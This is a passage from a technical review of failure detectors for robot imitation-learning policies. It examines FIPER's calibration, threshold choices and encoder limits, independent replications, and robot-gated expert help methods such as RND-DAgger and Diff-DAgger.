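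Römer and colleagues also tried an alarm that goes off when either score crosses its threshold. With the threshold setting from their main results, it caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successes. Entropy alone flagged 44% of them. If the windows were similar, the RND sum must have crossed its threshold in at least half of the successes. A condition met that often seldom blocks an entropy alarm, which would explain why RND changed so little in simulation.

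### Failure and harmless novelty

Römer and colleagues claim that the RND score can be used to distinguish failures from unfamiliar situations that the policy can handle. As evidence, they compare average scores, each divided by its threshold, for successes and failures under familiar and changed conditions. The most important comparison is between successes under changed conditions and failures under familiar ones. A score that measured only novelty would be higher for the successes, but RND's average was clearly higher for the failures, and the gap was larger than for logpZO or PCA-kmeans.

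This is evidence that RND responds to more than the changes the researchers introduced. But on the three simulated tasks, where the researchers could make the comparison, RND's balanced accuracy averages only 0.61.

The two results are compatible because an alarm depends on the highest score in a rollout, not the average. Suppose a successful rollout has 49 steps that score 0.4 times the threshold and one that scores 1.2 times the threshold, while a failed rollout has 25 steps at 0.4 and 25 at 1.5. The average scores are far apart, at 0.42 and 0.95 times the threshold, but both rollouts trigger an alarm.

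Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a larger gap between the average scores for failures and successes doesn't necessarily mean better detection, and give PCA-kmeans as an example. Conversely, the gap was generally smaller for action scores than for observation scores, but entropy, an action score, was more accurate than any of the observation scores.

The averages also include the steps after something has gone wrong. If the T-shaped block gets stuck at the wrong angle, for example, the rest of the rollout may look unlike any successful one, even if it started in familiar conditions. A high average for such a rollout doesn't show that the score rose in time to predict the failure.

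### Calibration on the training rollouts

Römer and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that FIPER flags a new successful rollout under familiar conditions with probability at most δ. Their proof covers both a threshold that is constant over time and a band around the average score at each step, which they adapted from Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini's *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021). The bound also holds for the combined alarm because it sounds only when both scores exceed their thresholds.

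The proof requires separate rollouts for training RND and for setting the threshold, but Römer and colleagues used the same rollouts for both so they only had to collect one dataset. This probably makes the threshold too low.

FIPER's PushT results can be used to check the proposition's bound, which applies because RND's reported results use the constant threshold. The test set contained about 60 successes under familiar conditions and 44 with a changed T. RND flagged 69% of all successes, or about 71. Even if these included all 44 with a changed T, the other 27 were under familiar conditions. RND therefore flagged at least 45% of the familiar successes, when the bound should have kept this to about 10% or less. The same calculation for the sorting task gives at least 20%.

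Römer and colleagues noticed that false alarms exceeded the chosen rate. They point out that their tests include changed conditions, which the bound doesn't cover, and suggest that separate training rollouts and more calibration data might help. The changed conditions can't explain the 27 familiar successes on PushT. The familiar test rollouts also seem unlikely to have been unusual, because logpZO receives the same embeddings and flagged only 7% of all successes. The most likely cause is that RND was trained on the same rollouts used to calibrate it.

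A team can avoid the problem by training RND on some of the successful rollouts and setting the threshold with the others. Fifty rollouts are enough to split this way, but splitting ten would leave too few for either purpose.

### Ten rollouts and a 1% false-alarm rate

Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten values of 1 − δ, from 0.90 to 0.99, because they found no single best value and didn't want to pick one that favoured a particular method. With the ten rollouts of a real task, the finite-sample rule in their appendix gives a finite constant threshold only at 0.90.

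The other nine settings would each have a TPR of zero, so the average TPR could not exceed 0.10. But RND with a constant threshold had an average TPR of 0.98 on the chair task and 0.77 on the rope task, so the experiments must have used a different rule.

The main text of *FIPER* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) and the documentation of its published code describe the threshold rule as an ordinary quantile of the ten highest scores. With the usual interpolation, every setting from 0.90 to 0.99 puts the threshold between the second-highest value and the highest. The ten settings therefore give nearly the same threshold, which supports a false-alarm rate between 1/11 and 2/11, even when it is labelled 1%.

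The band needs still more data, because one group of rollouts sets the average and another sets the width. If Römer and colleagues split the ten rollouts equally, five set the width, and the lowest rate they can support is 1/6, or about 17%. Even in simulation, an equal split of the 50 rollouts would leave 25 to set the width, and the lowest rate those can support is 1/26, or about 4%.

The simulated experiments in *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) follow FIPER's procedure with only 20 calibration rollouts per task. With 20 rollouts, the limit is 1/21, or about 5%, even if the threshold is constant.

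### The threshold behind the best results

FIPER's reported averages use a third threshold, which varies over time and treats each step separately. Proposition 1 doesn't cover this threshold. Römer and colleagues chose it because the two thresholds the proposition does cover tend to raise alarms late, so they detect failures instead of predicting them.

In the main text and the code documentation, this threshold is the 1 − δ quantile of the calibration scores at each step. A remark in the appendix gives a different formula, μ(t) + cσ(t), where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation at step t, and c comes from the Gaussian distribution (about 2.33 for a rate of 1%). Because it assumes that the scores are Gaussian, this formula can put the threshold above all ten calibration scores and appear to reach a rate of 1%. Even if the assumption holds, that rate applies to one step and not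 to a whole rollout.

The effect of the choice is visible when both scores must exceed their thresholds:

| Threshold | Accuracy | TPR | TNR | Detection time | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Band | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Constant | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The band is as accurate as the threshold used for the main results and produces fewer than half as many false alarms. A team that wants the false-alarm bound could therefore use the band with separate training rollouts, if it can accept later alarms and more missed failures.

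Like Xu and colleagues' time-varying threshold, the band and the step-by-step threshold can raise false alarms when a robot succeeds at an unusual pace, for instance because it has to retry a grasp.

### Choosing the settings on the test tasks

For each method, Römer and colleagues report the window length and threshold type with the highest TWA across all five test tasks, chosen from windows of 1 to 50 steps and three threshold types. They reasonably argue that using the same window for all methods would favour some over others, and the baselines benefited from the same selection. But FIPER has two windows to choose, so it had more chances to score well by luck.

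All the reported figures are probably also higher than a new user would get, because choosing the settings the same way would require failed rollouts, which FIPER is supposed to make unnecessary. A better test would choose the settings on four tasks and measure accuracy on the fifth.

The selected windows don't fit the argument for short windows very well. For RND alone, the best window was one step, which means no summing. For FIPER, the best windows were 25 and 50 steps. The longest chair rollout has 22 steps, so on that task both sums cover every step since the start.

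Römer and colleagues warn that sums over a whole rollout tend to detect failures by their length. The code can add to this effect because, by default, it repeats the last threshold when a test rollout outlasts the calibration rollouts. If every step scores 1 and the last threshold is 12, a sum over 25 steps triggers an alarm at step 13, although no single step is unusual.

However, rollout length doesn't seem to explain most of FIPER's alarms. On the chair task, the average alarm in a failed rollout came around step six, and the average rollout lasted eight steps. On the other four tasks, the average alarm came about halfway through an average rollout or earlier.

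### What a frozen encoder gains and hides

Römer and colleagues also tried RND on the camera images, which is closer to the original method, and report that it did significantly worse than RND on embeddings. They attribute this to the encoder, which learns together with the policy and so filters out details that don't affect the actions. RND on raw images can't separate this visual noise from the features that matter, which leads to false alarms. The encoder also reduces the number of rollouts that RND needs.

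If the encoder discards a difference between two scenes, the RND score can't reflect it, even with a larger RND network, more outputs or longer training.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which an unconstrained feature extractor can map familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same place in feature space, making the model confident about both. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) attributes this to the way networks trained to predict labels ignore features irrelevant to the task, which is also one of their strengths. A policy's encoder learns from demonstrated actions in a similar way, so it may discard whatever did not affect those actions.

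This is harmless if the discarded feature is the colour of a tablecloth. But suppose every demonstration uses a plastic cup, and the encoder keeps the cup's position but discards its material. If someone puts a full glass in the same place, the embedding may hardly change. The policy will then grip the glass as firmly as the plastic, and the RND score will stay low until the glass slips or breaks.

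FIPER's second condition doesn't help here, because the policy generates its actions from the same embedding. If two scenes have the same embedding, the policy samples from the same action distribution, so the expected entropy is also the same. To detect changes that don't alter the embedding, a detector needs an input that doesn't pass through the policy's encoder, such as features from a separate image network or readings from a force sensor in the gripper.

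Another option is to train the encoder to preserve differences between inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) found that the feature densities of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped in image classifiers trained without such a constraint, but not in those trained with it. Using this on a robot would require retraining the policy, and *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* warns that a constraint chosen for detecting unfamiliar datasets may not give good uncertainty estimates close to the training data. The constraint could also bring back some of the irrelevant detail that made RND on images unreliable.

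### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have since run FIPER on their own robots. *ReAP* (2026) compares it with RND and logpZO on three real tasks. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Task | Policy's success rate | RND | logpZO | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 60% | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.513 |
| Stacking plates | 75% | 0.721 | 0.893 | 0.759 |
| Picking up cubes | 50% | 0.695 | 0.632 | 0.800 |
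| Average | | 0.693 | 0.725 | 0.691 |

FIPER was clearly better than RND on the cubes and close to chance on the cloth. Adding the entropy condition made no difference on average, but it increased runtime because the policy has to sample many action chunks. The measured runtime was about 225 milliseconds with FIPER and 83 milliseconds with RND, and the policy itself takes 67 milliseconds.

In the real-robot tests of *RAFAIL* (2026), RND and logpZO had the highest accuracy on a pick-and-place task, ahead of entropy and FIPER. For several of the detectors compared, the balance between caught failures and false alarms varied from task to task.

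In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared FIPER's RND score with a small network that monitors only the actions. Their network uses the size of each action chunk and its disagreement with the previous one, and learns from labelled successes and failures. On simulated household tasks with the model π0.5, it caught most of the failures that RND caught and others that RND missed. In that setting, then, RND on the embeddings found few failures that couldn't also be detected from the actions. However, the comparison leaves out false alarms, and a detector can catch more failures by raising more of them.

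FIPER's first author has also become more doubtful about relying on observations. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) write that for large policies trained on many tasks, a shift in the observations is not by itself a reliable sign of coming failure. They train a small ensemble of flow-matching models and measure how much the models' velocity fields differ. A velocity field gives the directions in which a model moves random noise to turn it into actions. This method targets a weakness of FIPER's entropy score, which is also high when demonstrators acted in varied ways. Models that have all learned this variety should agree about it, so their disagreement is a better measure of missing data. The paper reports an overall accuracy eight percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

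## Experiments in which the score decides when to ask for help

In most of the rollout tests, researchers computed the score without acting on it. Every rollout ran to its end, so they could compare each alarm with a known outcome. When an alarm goes off on a working robot, the robot might stop, reset its arm, choose another plan or hand control to a person. If the person then finishes the task, nobody finds out whether the robot would have failed.

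An alarm's value depends on how much it improves task success and how much human effort it requires, and balanced accuracy measures neither. An alarm that comes too late to save the attempt still counts towards the true positive rate, and a needless call to a person is worse than the brief slowdown that a false alarm causes in Richter and Roy's race car.

### Learning from an expert's corrections

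In interactive imitation learning, the policy controls the robot, an expert sometimes takes over, and engineers retrain the policy on the expert's actions. The expert acts in situations that the policy's own mistakes led to, so the new data cover states missing from the original demonstrations.

The best-known interactive imitation learning method is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. Control switches at random between the policy and the expert, and the expert supplies an action at every step, even while the policy is in control. This is awkward for a human expert, whose actions only sometimes control the robot. In human-gated DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary, which requires constant attention. Robot-gated methods use a score to decide when to call the expert, who can do something else in the meantime.

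Extra expert data usually improve a policy regardless of how the collection times are chosen, so showing that a score picks useful moments requires a control that calls the expert at random or at fixed intervals, for the same total time. This control could do well when the difficult part of an episode is long. If a robot spends 60% of an episode stuck against a wall, about 60% of random calls will come while it is stuck. A good score can improve more on this control when the difficult part is brief, such as a grasp that takes up 5% of the episode.

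### RND-DAgger

Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, used RND to call the expert. Their method, RND-DAgger, has four steps:

1. Train the policy and the RND predictor on a small set of expert demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act until the RND score exceeds a threshold λ. In all three tasks, λ was twice the average score on the training data.
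3. Give the expert control until the score has stayed below λ for W consecutive steps.
4. After the expert has supplied a set number of new actions, retrain both networks on the enlarged dataset, recompute λ and repeat.

The waiting period W prevents many short handovers. In a simulated running task, setting W to five steps reduced handovers from 1,985 to 708 with little effect on performance.

The other two tasks were driving a car around a video-game track and reaching random goals in a 3D maze. The networks received positions, speeds and distance measurements, not camera images. Each method had eight runs, with an automatic expert in place of a human.

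Ensemble-DAgger calls the expert when several policies disagree, or when the policy's action differs too much from the expert's. Lazy-DAgger uses only the difference from the expert's action. The table also includes a version of Ensemble-DAgger with the waiting period added.

| Method | Laps completed | Running reward | Maze goals reached | Expert minutes (track, running, maze) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
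| Plain imitation | 88.3% | 2,455 | 36.7% | not given |
| DAgger | 94.0% | 2,343 | 45.0% | not given |
| Lazy-DAgger | 93.9% | 2,314 | 57.5% | not given |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 95.2% | 2,489 | 62.6% | 52.3, 11.8, 85.7 |
| Ensemble-DAgger with waiting period | 93.5% | 2,502 | 70.7% | 30.4, 7.4, 80.2 |
| RND-DAgger | 94.4% | 2,490 | 71.7% | 27.8, 6.6, 27.0 |

The interactive methods differ clearly in success only in the maze. Most of RND-DAgger's lead over Ensemble-DAgger there disappears when both use the waiting period, so the rule for returning control probably mattered more than the choice of score.

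RND-DAgger saved a lot of expert time in the maze. Ensemble-DAgger compares the policy's action with the expert's at every step, so the expert has to keep acting even while the robot is in control, whereas RND needs only the state. An alarm based only on disagreement within the ensemble would have the same advantage, but Biré and colleagues didn't test one.

The RND-DAgger experiments also didn't include a random or fixed-interval alarm. On the track, however, adding the waiting period to Ensemble-DAgger left the expert in control almost all the time, which amounts to collecting ordinary demonstrations. The resulting policy completed 93.5% of laps after 30.4 minutes of expert time, compared with 94.4% after 27.8 minutes for RND-DAgger. The difference in laps completed is too small to show that RND's timing helped, since the standard deviations are one to two percentage points.

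The maze results are better evidence for targeted alarms, because DAgger, which switches control at random, reached only 45.0% of the goals. But DAgger can switch at any step, so this comparison also mixes the effect of the alarm with that of the handover rule.

Biré and colleagues chose the settings for each method by its final performance. This takes only computing time with an automatic expert, but a team with a human expert would need a new round of corrections for every combination of settings it tried. The settings chosen for the track and the maze include zero layers for the RND networks. If this means no hidden layers, the networks were linear. For data that vary in every direction, the score would then depend on the predictor being incompletely trained.

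In a test on the track with a human expert, RND-DAgger performed about as well as human-gated DAgger with a similar number of demonstrations, and took much less of the expert's time. This was partly because the game ran faster than real time between alarms, which a physical robot can't do. The expert must also take over immediately, which Biré and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible or dangerous in a complex real-time setting.

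### When the policy changes but the score does not

Retraining the predictor lowers the RND score in states the expert has demonstrated. This reduces repeated requests for help, but the policy may not have learned the correction yet. If the expert shows once how to back away from a wall, the predictor's error in that state may soon be low while the policy still drives forward.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that uncertainty estimates with predefined thresholds adapt poorly as the policy improves. Its alternative takes the state and the robot's proposed action as input, and learns when to call for help by imitating a human supervisor's interventions. RND-DAgger partly addresses the criticism by recomputing its threshold before each round, but its score still doesn't take the policy's action into account.

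### Resetting or stopping a kitchen robot

In *Error-Aware Imitation Learning from Teleoperation Data for Mobile Manipulation* (2021), Wong, Tung and colleagues used reconstruction error to decide when to interrupt a policy. A simulated mobile robot performed five kitchen tasks, such as emptying a bowl into the bin and putting the bowl in the dishwasher. No person took over during the rollouts.

Their detector is a conditional variational autoencoder, meaning that its decoder receives some extra information along with the code. During training, the encoder receives a state and the state H steps later. The decoder receives the code and the earlier state, and reconstructs the later one. During a rollout, the detector reconstructs the current state s(t) from

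ŝ(t) = D(z, s(t − H)),

where D is the decoder and z is a code computed from both states. The score is the mismatch between s(t) and ŝ(t). It can therefore respond to an unusual change between two ordinary scenes, for instance if the bowl was in the gripper a moment ago and is now on the floor. But this is not a pure prediction, because the code also contains information about the current state.

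At the first alarm, the robot moves its arm to a default pose and tries again. If the score is still too high after the reset, or if alarms recur, the robot stops. Wong and colleagues suggest that it could then ask a human for help.

The simulator ran the same rollout with and without the detector, showing what would have happened without the alarm. The success rates below are averages over the five tasks, with 90 rollouts per task.

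| Training demonstrations | Success without detector | Success with detector | Precision | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced operator | 47.3% | 46.0% | 86–100% | 86–100% |
| Inexperienced operators | 20.9% | 22.9% | 90–98% | 44–95% |
| A few with furniture rearranged | 17.7% | 10.4% | 78–99% | 64–100% |

The detector did not generally improve success rates. With the experienced operator's demonstrations, the success rate fell on three tasks, stayed the same on one and rose on one, for a net loss of six successes in 450 rollouts. Wong and colleagues had not expected the reset to work consistently, because the policy received no new training data.

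With the furniture rearranged, the detector prevented 33 of the 80 successes, even though its precision and TPR look high. On one of these tasks, the policy failed 97.8% of the time, so a detector that flagged every rollout would have had a precision of 97.8% and a TPR of 100%. The actual detector had a precision of 98.9% and a TPR of 100%.

Stopping a failing robot can still be worthwhile if it prevents damage, but the experiment did not measure damage. It also did not include a control that reset the arm at random times. Such a control would help explain why success at setting the table from a dresser rose from 7.7% to 15.6% with the inexperienced operators' data. The alarm may have come at the right moments, or an occasional return to the default pose may help this policy regardless of timing.

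The detector also missed more failures when it learned from inexperienced operators' demonstrations. Wong and colleagues suggest that these noisy demonstrations covered a wider range of states. This fits the digit tests, in which autoencoders trained on more varied shapes were better at copying unfamiliar ones.

On the experienced operator's data, reconstruction error had an average precision and true positive rate of about 94% each, compared with 85% and 75% for the KL divergence of the same autoencoder's code. However, Wong and colleagues set the KL threshold only roughly, using a single task. Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking on camera images from a navigating robot.

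### Choosing a familiar plan

A score can also guide a robot without involving a person. In *ReDiffuser*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) applied RND to a diffusion model that plans from recorded data. The model's plans can vary in quality from one sample to the next, so they trained RND to measure confidence in each plan. They also used this measure to adapt the planning horizon, and report state-of-the-art results on standard offline reinforcement learning datasets. FIPER's action-scoring variant of RND comes from this method.

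Picking the plan with the lowest score requires no threshold, as with Pomerleau's choice among driving networks, but the robot would still need an absolute limit on the score to decide when to stop. The appropriate control for this use of RND is to pick at random from the same plans. Comparing the two would show how much the score adds to sampling alone.

In *Curiosity-Diffuser*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use RND while generating the plan. At each denoising step, they shift the plan to lower its RND score, which should reduce the number of plans the robot has to sample. They also train the predictor on partly noised plans, because it has to score unfinished ones. A second term shifts the plan towards a higher predicted reward, since otherwise the robot might choose familiar movements that never complete the task.

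This method depends on the gradient of the RND score. Nikulin and colleagues found that this gradient is noisy with an ordinary target network, so a score that ranks finished plans well may still be a poor guide for generating them. Liu and colleagues report better task performance in simulation and on real robots, and behaviour closer to the training data. The closer match to the training data is less informative because the method optimises for familiarity.

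### The diffusion policy's own loss

RND-DAgger's score does not depend on the action, and an ensemble of policies can disagree simply because the demonstrations contain several good actions for the same state. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) avoids both problems by using the diffusion policy's training loss as the score.

To train a diffusion policy, engineers mix a demonstrated action chunk a with random noise ε:

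x = √α · a + √(1 − α) · ε.

The noise level depends on α, which lies between 0 and 1. Given x, the noise level and the observation, the network in Diff-DAgger predicts

v = √α · ε − √(1 − α) · a.

If the prediction is v̂, the corresponding estimate of the original action is â = √α · x − √(1 − α) · v̂. Substituting x and v into this formula shows that

‖v − v̂‖² = ‖a − â‖² / (1 − α).

The loss is a reconstruction error for the action, weighted more heavily at low noise levels. Like an autoencoder's bottleneck, the noise hides part of the action, which the network has to restore using the observation and the patterns it learned from the demonstrations.

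At runtime, the policy generates an action chunk. The detector adds noise to the chunk 512 times, at random levels, and averages the losses to get a score. The limit for this score is a high percentile of the losses on the training data, usually the 99th. In most tasks, the detector calls the expert after two consecutive scores above the limit, and the expert then completes the task.

Suppose half the demonstrations steer left around an obstacle (a = −1) and half steer right (a = 1). With α = 0.9, an ideal denoiser restores either action almost perfectly. It pulls the unsafe action a = 0 towards −1 or 1, so the average squared error is about 0.75. An RND score computed from the observation alone would be the same for all three actions.

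The loss also has a weakness, because it is computed with the same network that generates the action. Similarly, Bouman and Heskes' decoded images had low reconstruction errors because they were the autoencoder's own outputs. In an unfamiliar scene, a policy might generate an ordinary action and then restore it accurately. Experiments are needed to show whether the loss rises in such scenes.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether the alarms matched failures, using policies that succeeded about half the time. They then used the alarms to collect expert data and retrained the policies. The table covers the simulated tasks with camera images. Its first two numeric columns describe Diff-DAgger's alarms, and the rest give the final success rates.

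| Task | TPR | TNR | Plain imitation | Ensemble-DAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 0.88 | 0.77 | 85% | 83% | 94% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, one expert | 0.83 | 0.92 | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, two experts | 1.00 | 0.52 | 71% | 59% | 79% |
| Plugging in a charger | 0.68 | 0.82 | 49% | 37% | 84% |

Diff-DAgger's balanced accuracy averages 0.80 over these tasks, compared with 0.49 for Ensemble-DAgger. When two experts rotated the block in opposite directions, Ensemble-DAgger caught only 29% of failures. Lee and colleagues think the conflicting demonstrations raised the ensemble's normal level of disagreement, so real novelty no longer stood out. They did not compare Diff-DAgger's loss with RND or any other score based on the observation alone.

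Diff-DAgger beat plain imitation with the same number of expert demonstrations on all four tasks, both with images and with exact object positions as input. The advantage is more impressive because an intervention usually starts partway through a task and so contains fewer expert actions than a full demonstration. On a real robot, with 20 trials per task, success rose from 60% to 80% for stacking and from 80% to 95% for putting bread in a toaster.

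Ensemble-DAgger did worse than plain imitation in seven of the eight simulated comparisons, so poorly chosen interventions can be less useful than ordinary demonstrations. This suggests that timing matters, but it doesn't show how a random alarm would perform, because an alarm can be worse than random. On the charger task, Ensemble-DAgger flagged 22% of failures and 73% of successes, so it called the expert mostly when the robot didn't need help.

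In Diff-DAgger, the expert takes over automatically if the robot reaches the time limit without finishing or asking for help. An easy control would have been to switch off the score and keep only this rule. Comparing this control with the full method would show how much of the improvement comes from collecting expert data in failed situations and how much from detecting them early.
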